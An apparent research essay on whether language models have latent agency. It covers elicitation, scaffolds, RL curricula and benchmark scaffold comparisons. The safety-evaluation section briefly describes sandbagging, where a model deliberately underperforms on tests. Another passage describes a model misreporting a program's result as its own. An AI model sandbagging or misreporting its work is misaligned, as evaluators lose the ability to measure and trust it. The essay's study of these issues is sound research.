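Ruthenis replied that the two cases were different because reasoning had shown early promise. Telling a model to think step by step improved its test scores almost as soon as people tried it. Nobody had found a comparable trick for agents, and he knew of no evidence that a prompt such as "be madly obsessed with your goal" helped. He accepted that the next simple trick might work, and said his remaining 20% was on that possibility.

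This is a good answer to Nesov's example. People had been trying to elicit both abilities from the same models, and simple prompts had worked for only one. That success makes the failure to elicit the other ability more informative.

Ruthenis was wrong to say that there were no signs of life. Davidson and colleagues had already described Reflexion, a 2023 scaffold that shows GPT-4 its actions and their results, prompts it to say how it could have done better, and includes the answer in the prompt for its next attempt. This significantly improved GPT-4's results on multi-step tasks. METR's rise from 5% to nearly 40% may be another sign. Ruthenis could object that part of METR's gain came from more training, and that learning from a failed attempt at a short task is far short of general agency. But step-by-step prompting was also far short of what reasoning models did later.

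Nesov answered this last point by distinguishing prompted reasoning from the long reasoning he had in mind, which is a search within one text of up to about 100,000 tokens. In such a search, the model tries an approach, reaches a dead end, and uses what it learned there to avoid similar ones. He said prompting had never produced this, and that adding the word "Wait" to make a prompted model continue did not extend its reasoning indefinitely. Trained reasoning also gained far more from each extra token than repeated sampling did. He thought prompts in early 2025 were about as hopeless at eliciting agency as they had once been at eliciting long reasoning.

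A more recent account of the history partly supports him. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, say that reasoning models did not arrive sooner partly because earlier models did not benefit much from more computation when answering. RL made models better at using it.

Nesov's answer weakens the contrast Ruthenis drew, but it also makes Nesov's own position harder to test. If even step-by-step prompting doesn't count as an early sign of long reasoning, an ability could go undetected until somebody finds the right training. Nesov suggested that future interpretability work, which studies what happens inside a model, might show that an ability is absent. Until then, no number of failed attempts to elicit an ability can refute his hypothesis. Ruthenis's position is similarly hard to refute when he supposes that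 a solution was somewhere in the training data.

They also disagreed about scale. Ruthenis asked why agency should first appear in GPT-8 and not in GPT-5. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had led him to expect it in GPT-4, but GPT-4 looked like a sharper GPT-3.5. Nesov explained that the model numbers were only stand-ins. He expected that a model fine-tuned on a little data could show an ability at a much smaller scale than a model that showed it spontaneously. If so, it isn't surprising that a base model doesn't act like an agent, or that AutoGPT failed, since AutoGPT added prompts and software to GPT-4 but no training.

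Nesov's view would gain a lot of support if a small amount of training on agent tasks made a model better at long, unfamiliar tasks in many domains. Ruthenis would look right if the model improved only on tasks similar to the ones it trained on, or if each improvement took far more computation than the last.

### Why safety evaluators care

Companies test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and they can't wait for this argument to be settled. If a tester fails to bring out an ability that a user later finds, the test result was too low. The difference between what the tester got from the model and what someone else could get is often called the elicitation gap. METR's GPT-4 scores show that it can be large, since anyone who judged GPT-4 by the base model's 5% would have missed most of what people were getting out of it by mid-2024.

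Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggested that companies leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

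Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubt that testing before release can be enough. They describe three sources of improvement that a developer may fail to anticipate:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation when the model answers.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning.
- Asset gain comes from resources the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

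Goemans and colleagues think most products built on leading models add little to what those models can do, but some add a lot. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave an LLM tools such as a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first LLM agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code. Such scaffolds are cheap compared with training a model, and successful designs spread freely. Goemans and colleagues also argue that as models improve, simple tools add less while complex scaffolds can add more.

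They therefore suggest that developers stop looking for the absolute limit of a model's abilities and instead ask what someone could get out of the model with a given budget and amount of time. Even then, they say, developers may not be able to foresee everything users will do. They argue from examples in a position paper and call for better ways to measure such gains.

Evaluators' caution is weak evidence about whether LLMs have latent agency. If a group combines a model with classified data and the result is dangerous, a tester needs to know about the danger regardless of whether it came from the weights or the data. A tester might also think hidden agency quite unlikely and still leave a safety margin, because missing a dangerous ability could be much worse than delaying a harmless model.

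Some evidence suggests that the choice of testing software does not always matter much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a new set of tasks and new evaluation infrastructure. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The new estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This is mildly reassuring, but two well-built test setups could still miss the same ability.

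A model might also score too low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's MALT dataset collects natural and prompted examples of this and other behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations. Better scaffolding might not help a tester here, since the model may already be able to do the task.

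## The case that training and software can supply the agency

Nesov's view requires the ability to be in the model's weights before anyone brings it out. Other critics of Ruthenis can grant that a base model has no agency and still expect developers to build an agent from it by training it further or adding software around it.

### Training in many environments

In the comments on *A Bear Case*, Kokotajlo and Ruthenis narrowed their disagreement to one skill, staying on track through long tasks of any kind, which both thought AI systems most needed to improve. Kokotajlo thought the systems had been getting better at it for several years and would continue to, especially as developers scaled up RL on many different environments. He gave even odds that AI could replace a really good software engineer at a leading AI company by some point in 2028, and perhaps a 30% chance that this would happen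 in the 2030s.

Training a model on varied tasks should strengthen general habits that it could then use on tasks it has never seen. A model trained only to repair code can earn rewards with tricks that work only on code. If it also has to win games, run a simulated shop and answer questions by researching them on the web, those tricks help with only one of its tasks, while keeping a list of unfinished work or dropping a failed approach helps with all of them.

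Ruthenis objected that the most important parts of such work are hard to check. Software can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Kokotajlo answered that long tasks would teach this judgement indirectly. A model can prove a list of simple lemmas, the small results used as steps towards larger ones, without learning which lemmas are useful. But it would have to learn this to prove a theorem requiring many months of exploration, because otherwise it would never finish.

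Ruthenis thought this led to a catch-22. RL needs some successes to reward, and a model that chooses its lemmas badly will almost never complete the long proof. He imagined developers having to sample a million attempts of a million tokens each, or a trillion tokens in total, to get one good answer.

Successes become this rare quickly as tasks get longer. In the earlier example of compounding errors, the agent gets 95% of its steps right and finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. It would finish a 500-step task about once in 140 billion attempts.

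Another participant doubted that successes would be so rare. He pointed to an experiment in which even a tiny model, with 70 million weights, did surprisingly well on a set of mathematics problems when it had 10,000 attempts at each. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with that many attempts can guess some short answers correctly, and rewarding a lucky guess doesn't teach good reasoning.

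Kokotajlo's own answer was a curriculum, in which developers start with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves. In the same example, the agent completes the 50-step task at least once in about half of all batches of eight attempts, which is enough to learn from. If training then cuts the error rate from 5% per step to 1%, the agent will finish 250-step tasks about 8% of the time, so developers can move on to those. At an error rate of 0.1%, they can move on to 2,500 steps. The agent never has to train on tasks it always fails, but its error rate has to keep falling in proportion to the length of the tasks.

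Kokotajlo guessed that companies would double both the size of their problem set and the average length of the problems every six months. If the average started at one hour, it would reach 1,024 hours in five years, about half a year of full-time work. This would also be expensive, because doubling both makes the total amount of work in the set grow fourfold every six months, or about a millionfold in five years.

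Ruthenis predicted that this would "somehow not work" beyond some length. He thinks a complicated job requires a representation worked out from first principles, instead of the overlapping templates that models learn. The model would have to arrive at that representation by chance before RL could reward it, and he puts the odds of that at about zero. A curriculum wouldn't help, in his view, because RL on written reasoning only brings out abilities the model already has. He therefore expects a fixed horizon that takes steeply more computing power to extend.

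It matters how steeply the cost rises with task length. If the cost quadruples with each doubling of length, ten-hour tasks cost 100 times as much as one-hour tasks. If the cost doubles with every additional hour, they cost 512 times as much, and hundred-hour tasks are out of reach. Neither man gave a formula, and Ruthenis put a question mark after "exponentially".

His reply is also hard to reconcile with his main claim. If RL can only bring out what is already there, then an RL-trained agent with general agency must have had it in latent form before the training. He could instead accept that RL can add something new, but then he has one less reason to expect the curriculum to stall. He can hold both claims only as long as agents get no further than the limited horizon he predicted.

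One commenter proposed training on competitive games, where the automatic check only has to record who won. This would also avoid the catch-22, since two equally skilled players each win about half the time however hard the game gets. But the skill would have to carry over to work that isn't a game.

Coding agents improved a great deal after this exchange. The programmer Simon Willison, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, attributes the change in 2025 to reasoning models that developers trained with RL on code, where success is easy to verify. In February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought coding agents basically started working the previous December and credited their long-term coherence and tenacity, among other things. Kokotajlo expected this kind of progress, and it counts against Ruthenis's doubts about large software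 projects. But Ruthenis also predicted that RL would make LLMs reliable in some fixed environments and that they would fail outside them, so much of the progress in coding is compatible with his view. The improvement may also not be due to the model alone. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, singles out Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in combination with the Claude Code harness.

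### One part of a brain

Seth Herd, who modelled brain function with neural networks for about 23 years before turning to AI safety, agreed with almost everything Ruthenis wrote about LLMs. But he still expected human-level AI fairly soon, and thought the LLM itself didn't need to get any better. He compared present models to a genius who is almost useless because they can't form new memories and can hardly organise their thoughts.

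Herd had described the missing parts in 2023, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. A cognitive architecture models the mind as separate systems that work together. Herd proposes putting an LLM at the centre of one and building rough software equivalents of the other systems.

| Part of the brain | What it contributes | Counterpart in an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior cortex | Fast, automatic use of language and knowledge | The LLM |
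| Prefrontal cortex | Staying on task | Prompts that set subgoals, check results and bring back the main goal |
| Hippocampus and medial temporal cortex | Remembering single events | A search through saved records of earlier steps |
| Basal ganglia | Deciding when to stop and think | A routine that estimates reward and risk, and asks for more thought when the choice is unclear |

Psychologists call the second of these executive function. When someone uses a chatbot, Herd argues, the user provides it by having a goal, writing a prompt, judging the answer and trying again if it isn't good enough. In AutoGPT, a script did crude versions of these jobs. Unlike Ruthenis, Herd thought AutoGPT was already an agent in most important senses, because it pursued goals and made its own subgoals. He compared its loops and distractions to the behaviour of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex and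 basal ganglia, and proposed simple remedies, such as regularly asking the model whether its recent actions look repetitive.

Herd expects the parts to help one another. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. An extra call to the model works out which step went wrong, and the agent needs that diagnosis to choose which memories to look for. If the order itself failed, it searches its memory for purchases on similar websites. If it couldn't find a hairbrush, it searches for times when a shop used another name for one.

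A commenter under Ruthenis's essay asked how anyone would train a complete architecture to pursue goals, since developers had billions of pieces of text for training LLMs but hardly any examples of such a system at work. The commenter added that practice on long tasks would be slow and that open-ended tasks have no clear measure of success. Herd replied that people learn to hunt by combining smaller skills, such as running and looking for tracks, and testing specific ideas about what they still need to learn, rather than by repeating whole hunts until one succeeds. He thought LLMs already had roughly adult-level ability at many simple tasks, so an agent could start from there.

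The same commenter worried that the LLM's errors would spread through the rest of the system. He described a model that got a sum wrong, ran a program that produced the right answer, then repeated its wrong answer and falsely attributed the program's result to a rounding error. Herd answered that people's first thoughts are often wrong too, and that an agent would need a routine for deciding which facts matter and checking them against other sources. Such checking works when it is independent of the agent, as with a test the agent can't edit, but less well when the same LLM has to judge whether the check succeeded, as in the commenter's example. Much of the executive function in Herd's design consists of further calls to the LLM, so a model with poor judgement would also supervise itself poorly.

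Self-directed learning is the least developed part of Herd's proposal. Claude was playing Pokémon badly at the time, and he admitted that episodic memory alone wouldn't make it good at the game and that people had barely started to build the learning process it would need. That process is close to the on-the-job learning that Patel finds missing. Herd thought the remaining work needed no breakthroughs, only effort in fairly obvious directions. Another commenter, who largely agreed with the diagnosis, couldn't tell whether the work would take two years or two decades, and thought the lack of a working version of each part was evidence that it wasn't easy.

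Herd's 2026 LessWrong profile still compares LLMs to people with no episodic memory and very little executive function. He has not helped build an architecture that adds these abilities, partly because he isn't sure it would make AI safer. He knows the brain well, and his approach is a plausible research programme. But the brain's parts developed together, so their working together in people is only weak evidence that software versions will work together around an LLM.

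### The model, the scaffold and the user

A human programmer converting 300 files relies on version control, a test suite, a list of the files that remain, and colleagues who know why two modules have an odd date format. Without these she might well fail, but nobody would conclude that she had no agency. On the systems view, the same reasoning applies to LLMs, and agency belongs to the model, its scaffold and its users together.

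The sociologists Timaite and Castelle go further in *Agents without Agency* (2025), denying that agency is a property of any individual, human or machine. They treat it as something people attribute to one another, with two dimensions taken from linguistic anthropology. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and what rights and duties they recognise. Both dimensions differ between a person walking, driving a car, and sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car. After an accident with the self-driving car, people disagree about who is accountable.

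If this is right, Ruthenis was wrong to look for a seed of agency inside the model. But it doesn't help anyone who hopes to add agency with training or software. Timaite and Castelle find little of what they call agency in current AI agents. They ask whether users would blame an agent that can't learn from the blame, or give it a gift and expect one in return. By their standard, a better harness would not be enough, because people or courts would also have to hold the system answerable. This is separate from competence, since an agent could convert all 300 files without a mistake while its owner remained responsible for everything it did. Their idea of flexibility is more relevant here, because several people and machines can share it.

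The comparison with human aids shows that an agent can need outside help, but people and LLM agents differ in who arranges that help. The programmer decided to keep a list, and she will change it when it stops being useful. With most LLM agents, an engineer decided in advance what the harness would store and when it would run a check. A model that set up its own notes for an unfamiliar job, and revised them when they led to mistakes, would be much closer to the human case.

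Kokotajlo suggested that AI systems could speed up AI research considerably even if they could only do jobs that one worker can hand to the next. A sceptic replied that someone first has to divide the problem well, which is itself hard. Another participant defended bureaucracies, which divide work in this way, as flawed but essential to modern civilisation. A further commenter thought bureaucracies work because their members can ignore the official division of labour when it gets in the way of something useful. If so, institutions depend on their members' agency, and a group of models that each did only its assigned step would lack it.

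The systems view can also make it too easy to count a system as an agent. A carpenter with a hammer can build a house, but that is no evidence that the hammer has agency. If a user chooses the problem, picks the best of ten suggestions and notices whenever the agent goes wrong, the combined system has agency, but the user may be supplying nearly all of it. Any test of such a system therefore has to state which people are part of it and how much they do.

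### Cheaply and generally

If training or software can supply agency, it matters much less whether the base model already had it. Ruthenis could be right about base models even if companies sold agents that finished month-long projects. The cost of adding agency and the range of work the resulting agents can handle would then matter more.

Suppose a company has an agent that can replace date libraries and now wants it to run an online shop. Engineers might have to build a simulated shop, train the model in it for months and write new checks, then start again for the next job, which would be like the Egyptian army's scripts. Or the same model and harness might need only a description of the business and access to its accounts. If that system could then keep the shop running through unforeseen problems, and do as well at other unfamiliar jobs, it would have general agency by Ruthenis's own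 definition.

Even a very expensive training run could be a cheap way to achieve this, because a developer pays for it once and can then run as many copies of the model as its computers can handle. But training separately for every occupation would be expensive even if each run cost little. The most useful evidence is therefore whether each new kind of job takes less preparation than the last, and how much the cost rises each time the tasks double in length.

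## What the need for help can prove

Ruthenis infers from the help LLM agents get that they lack an ability. Whether this follows depends on what it means for a model to have an ability, and on how much help developers would give a model that had it.

### Succeeding if it tried

When someone says that a friend can swim, they mean roughly that she would swim if she tried. Philosophers have adapted this conditional analysis to language models. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, and the scaffold.

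A model counts as "trying" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This doesn't imply that the model has a will. An evaluator can check whether a model is trying to do X by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt also told the model to answer 57 to every question, it would probably answer 57 to 24 + 34 as well, and the evaluator could tell that it wasn't adding.

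The same check exposes memorised answers. A model that saw a benchmark in training may answer the original questions correctly but fail when the evaluator changes a few details. It scores well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test, which is roughly what Ruthenis suspects of LLMs in general.

On the conditional account, a model that needs help may still have the ability, because success under one favourable set of conditions is enough. Someone who needs glasses to read, for example, can still read. This holds only if the help doesn't do the task itself. If the prompt contains the solution, the model is copying, and its success is no evidence of whether it can solve the problem.

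The account doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds. Below a tiny probability of success, ε, a problem is practically impossible for the model. Above a higher probability, δ, the model has a stable ability and isn't just making lucky guesses. Many long tasks fall between the two. An agent that finishes a project once in 50 attempts is no use to a customer, but RL can reward its occasional successes. People could agree on everything this agent does and still differ over whether to call its ability absent or latent.

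The account also works better for addition than for agency. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) discusses a famous objection by the philosophers Lehrer and Chisholm that someone may be unable to try. A man might be so afraid of spiders that he can't bring himself to reach for one. He would succeed in picking one up if he tried, yet it seems wrong to say that he can.

Similarly, an LLM agent might convert the first 150 files correctly and then start rewriting the documentation, which nobody asked for. Its output would no longer be directed at replacing the date library, so an evaluator who strictly followed the conditional account would discard the rest of the run as a non-attempt. If every run ended this way, the model could still qualify as able to do the job, provided it would finish if it kept trying. But continuing to try is most of what Ruthenis means by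 agency, so a test of agency has to count a lost goal as a failure.

### Infants, a chimpanzee and fair tests

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to LLMs and warns that a single success or failure does not establish whether a model has a capacity. For example, a base model may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format but still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

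The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes an older case that came out differently. Infants readily drop their favourite toys, which might suggest that they don't know unsupported objects fall. But infants also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists tested them with puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated in the air, as if surprised, so they did know that unsupported objects fall.

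The other case is about language. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to talk, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because Nim failed even though he didn't need to speak.

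AutoGPT's failures in 2023 may have hidden what GPT-4 could do, just as the dropped toys hid what the infants knew. Ruthenis's argument works only if the two years of effort that followed were like Nim's schooling.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the capacity to meet a standard in a fair test, where unrelated factors don't interfere. They think researchers often overlook such factors. In one comparison of people and LLMs on sentences with nested clauses, the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

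Some obstacles are inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. These networks developed a general method, but for a while their memorised answers interfered with it and lowered their scores on new sums. This complicates Ruthenis's contrast between a model with templates and a model with a general method, because a network can have both at once.

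Someone could excuse any failure by calling the test unfair. Millière and Rathkopf limit this excuse by requiring the obstacle to be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Turning text into shell commands is independent of general agency, so a scaffold can do it without affecting the result. Planning, noticing mistakes and returning to the main goal are large parts of general agency, so they don't meet the requirement.

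By this standard, the minimal agent loop is close to a fair test. A file for storing notes is also fair, as long as the model decides what to write in it.

### An ability that appears only after training

When a model succeeds only after training, the training may have taught it the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. By this definition, Nesov's main example is a mistake, because long reasoning required RL or training on 1,000 worked solutions.

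The conditional account is less strict. Under it, a fine-tuned model counts as a new model, but success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. This account seems more useful in this dispute. A developer could put twenty worked examples in a prompt or train the model on the same twenty, and it would be odd if the model had the ability in one case and lacked it in the other.

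It is hard to say how little training is little enough. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, because the model fails in both cases. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), uses the errors the model makes as it learns:

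EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the model's error, in bits, on the first example just before it trains on that example, and ℓ₂ is the same for the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average error on new examples.

Suppose two models start with an error of 3 bits per example and finish at 0.5. The first already has the skill, and a single example shows it which skill to use, so its error falls to 0.5 immediately and its EDL is 2.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its error averages about 1.25 bits above the final level and its EDL is about 1,250 bits. The two models have the same starting and final scores, but the second needed about 500 times as much information.

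A single example can be enough when a model could reasonably respond in several ways and the example shows which one the user wants. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem". Teaching a skill takes more examples, especially if the skill has several parts. If it has ten parts and each example shows one at random, the model will need about 29 examples on average to see every part. Until then, it will keep failing on the parts it hasn't seen.

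Planning, keeping notes, noticing errors and changing approach may be separate parts of agency in this sense. If a base model has them all, a few demonstrations might get it to use them. If it lacks several, training should look more like the slow case.

Donoway and colleagues also warn that rapid early improvement may come from learning the answer format, and they recommend scoring only the answer itself. They illustrate their measure with deliberately simplified models, and the value it gives depends on the training method as well as the model. The measure is a scale from revealing an ability to teaching one, with no obvious point where revealing becomes teaching.

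### How much the help should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. Suppose a person starts at even odds on whether LLMs have a seed of agency, then learns that developers give them a great deal of help. The new probability that there is no seed is

P(no seed | help) = P(help | no seed) / [P(help | no seed) + P(help | seed)]

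The starting probabilities cancel because they are equal. The terms on the right are the probabilities that developers would give this much help in each case.

Suppose developers would help a model with probability 0.95 if it had no seed and 0.8 if it had one. Their help then raises the probability of no seed from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%. If they would help a model that had a seed with a probability of only 0.2, the probability of no seed rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.2), or about 83%. The same help is stronger evidence in the second case because developers would be less likely to give it to a model with a seed.

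It wouldn't be very surprising if companies built scaffolds even for a model that had general agency. A better scaffold that raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of failures customers face. Building it costs little compared with training a leading model, and a company that doesn't may lose customers to one that does. Employers also give manuals, checklists and reviews to capable new staff. An estimate of 0.8 for the probability that companies would build scaffolds for such a model may be too low.

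Ruthenis's argument therefore depends on his remark about AutoGPT. If a seed of agency would have been visible in the most naive setup, developers would have had much less reason to do everything else, and 0.2 might be about right. Anyone who thinks a seed could go unnoticed until developers found the right training should use a figure closer to 0.8.

Scaffolds, RL and elicitation also have a common cause, which is that companies want more useful products. Someone who has seen one of them should expect the others, whether or not models have a seed, so it would be a mistake to count them as three independent signs. Each would then multiply the odds by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, and together they would raise the probability to about 63%. With 0.2 in place of 0.8, it would rise to about 99%.

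Failed help is better evidence than the need for help, as it was with Nim. Suppose serious, well-funded attempts to make LLMs into general agents would fail with probability 0.9 if there were no seed and 0.3 if there were one. If they do fail, someone who gave "no seed" a probability of 50% should raise it to 75%. Ruthenis claims that the help has failed, so his argument is stronger than an inference from needing help to lacking agency. But it depends on whether the help has failed, which is an empirical question.

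How much failure proves also depends on how good the attempts were. If careless attempts would fail 80% of the time even when there was a seed, their failure raises the probability of no seed only to about 53%. Two years of work by several companies is a much better attempt than a weekend with AutoGPT, but Nesov's example of long reasoning suggests that developers may still have been using the wrong method.

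### Counting success and failure the same way

Suppose an agent gets lost halfway through the 300 files, and a sceptic concludes that the model has no latent ability. Engineers then improve the harness, the agent finishes the job, and the sceptic says that the engineers supplied the intelligence. Either conclusion might be right by itself, but someone who always reasons this way can never learn that a model has agency.

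If help fails 90% of the time without a seed and 30% of the time with one, it succeeds 10% of the time without a seed and 70% of the time with one. A success should therefore reduce the probability of no seed from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. A sceptic who credits the engineers is assuming that help often succeeds even without a seed, perhaps also 70% of the time. But then help fails 30% of the time with or without a seed, so a failure is not evidence about whether there is one. The sceptic can choose either set of numbers, but must use the same set for failures and successes.

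Believers in latent agency can make the opposite mistake by crediting the model with every success and blaming every failure on poor elicitation.

Sometimes the engineers have supplied the intelligence, as in the comparison with the Egyptian army. A good test should therefore use help that would be unlikely to work on a model without the ability. One example is a task-neutral scaffold, which engineers finish before they see the tasks and then leave unchanged. It can run commands and store notes, but it can't contain a decision about two modules with an odd date format. If a newer model completes the job with the same scaffold an older one failed with, the scaffold can't explain the difference.

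Training could still explain the newer model's performance. The developer may have trained it on hundreds of very similar jobs, which would move the engineers' help from the harness into the weights. The evaluator therefore needs to use tasks unlike the ones in training, or to measure how much help the engineers supplied.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer such a count. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights:

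C(T at score δ | θ) = min { length of P : P, using θ, scores at least δ on T }

T is the task, θ the model's weights and P the program. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so its length in bits measures very different kinds of help on the same scale. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model.

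On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pre-trained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest one, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Listing the answers to 1,000 problems with three-digit answers would take about 10,000 bits, and the list would be useless for any other problem. When they tried to adapt a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, they could get the trained version to 67.6%, but a version with random weights reached only 1.1%, so the help couldn't replace what the model had learned by predicting text.

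These lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. They leave out standard software libraries and the work of finding the program. An engineer might test thousands of prompts before finding a good short one. That search adds to the expense, but it can't supply much extra knowledge about the task, because choosing one program from all those of 4,358 bits conveys at most 4,358 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how short a program must be for the help to count as superficial, so they report how the score changes with the length.

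Help is harder to count when the model works as an agent, because people can help during the task. A user who picks the best of ten suggestions at each of 100 decisions supplies only about 330 bits, but those choices may be essential, as Ruthenis believes. An evaluator could test this by letting the model make the choices itself and measuring how much worse the results are.

The count also has to cover many jobs, because even a very short program for school mathematics shows only that the model is good at school mathematics. Each new job should add much less to the total for a general agent than for a model that needs a new script every time.

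### What each view predicts

A single result can fit more than one view. If elaborate scaffolds help newer models less, for example, the models may have had latent agency that became easier to use, or RL may have taught them to do what the scaffolds did. Ruthenis could say that newer models have more templates, so they need less help on familiar kinds of work. Success at long, unfamiliar tasks would be hard for him to explain, but it wouldn't show whether the agency came from predicting text or from later training. The amount of data needed to bring out the skill is better evidence of where it came from.

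The predictions in the table are tendencies, and people who share a view disagree about details.

| Test | Agency is missing | Agency is latent | Training and software can supply agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold gains across model generations | Gains stay within the jobs the scaffold was built for, and new kinds of job need new scripts | Elaborate scaffolds matter less as models improve, and a simple loop does nearly as well | General-purpose memory and control help across many jobs, until training takes over their work |
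| Data needed to elicit a skill | Small training sets change format and style, and each real skill needs a lot of data | About a thousand good examples greatly improve work on long tasks | The first skills need a lot of data, and later ones need less |
| Transfer after RL | Gains fade quickly outside the training environments | A little RL brings broad gains, including on tasks unlike those in training | Transfer grows as developers add more varied environments |
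| Long, unfamiliar tasks in a minimal loop | Agents lose track beyond some length, and extending it costs steeply more | Models succeed after light training of the right kind | Base models fail, while heavily trained models succeed or need only general-purpose additions |

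## How much scaffolds add, and whether stronger models need them less

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by testing the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds, and what the model adds by changing the model instead. Many published comparisons are less controlled because they use scores that different teams submitted for their own combinations of model and scaffold. Both kinds of comparison together are still enough to check Ruthenis's first premise, that more contrived scaffolds yield almost no improvement, and the rival prediction that a strong model does nearly as well in a simple loop.

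### Repairing software

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems selected from SWE-bench. In each one, an agent has to find and fix a fault in a real Python project, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. In public scores collected by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 33.6% of the problems with a scaffold called SWE-agent and 53.6% with PatchPilot, which leads the model through a structured repair procedure. The difference is 100 problems, which is a substantial improvement.

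GPT-4o, also from 2024, did best in Agentless, a scaffold that gave it hardly any freedom. Engineers fixed the order of the work in advance (locate the fault, repair it, check the repair), so there is no agent loop. GPT-4o solved 38.8% of the problems this way but only 23.2% in SWE-agent, where it chose its own steps. This fits the comparison with the Egyptian army, which also did well as long as others had made the decisions beforehand.

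Newer models depend less on the choice of scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in three publicly available scaffolds. One of these, the minimal loop mini-SWE-agent, solved 52.8% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5. The second score was less than a percentage point below that of OpenHands, a far richer scaffold with file editing and web browsing.

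These aren't controlled experiments, because the lowest score in the Opus range belongs to Opus 4 and the other two to Opus 4.5, and the teams used different reasoning settings. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in the minimal loop, so a fuller scaffold still added 5.6 points. A somewhat cleaner comparison is between the minimal loop and the scaffolds Anthropic used for its own published scores.

| Model | Minimal loop | Anthropic's scaffold | Difference in points | Share of the loop's failures removed |
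|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

Much of the apparent decline in the advantage of Anthropic's scaffold comes from scores approaching a ceiling. The advantage fell by more than half in percentage points, but a model that already solves 77% of the problems can gain at most 23 points. As a share of the problems the minimal loop failed, the advantage fell only from 23% to 18%.

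That ceiling may be well below 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them in almost any scaffold.

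### A prediction that failed

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled experiment and registered predictions before collecting data, including one that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and answering them takes web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. Five models had three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds, and Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. The scaffolds were:

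- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plays three roles: dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh call to the model then carries it out.

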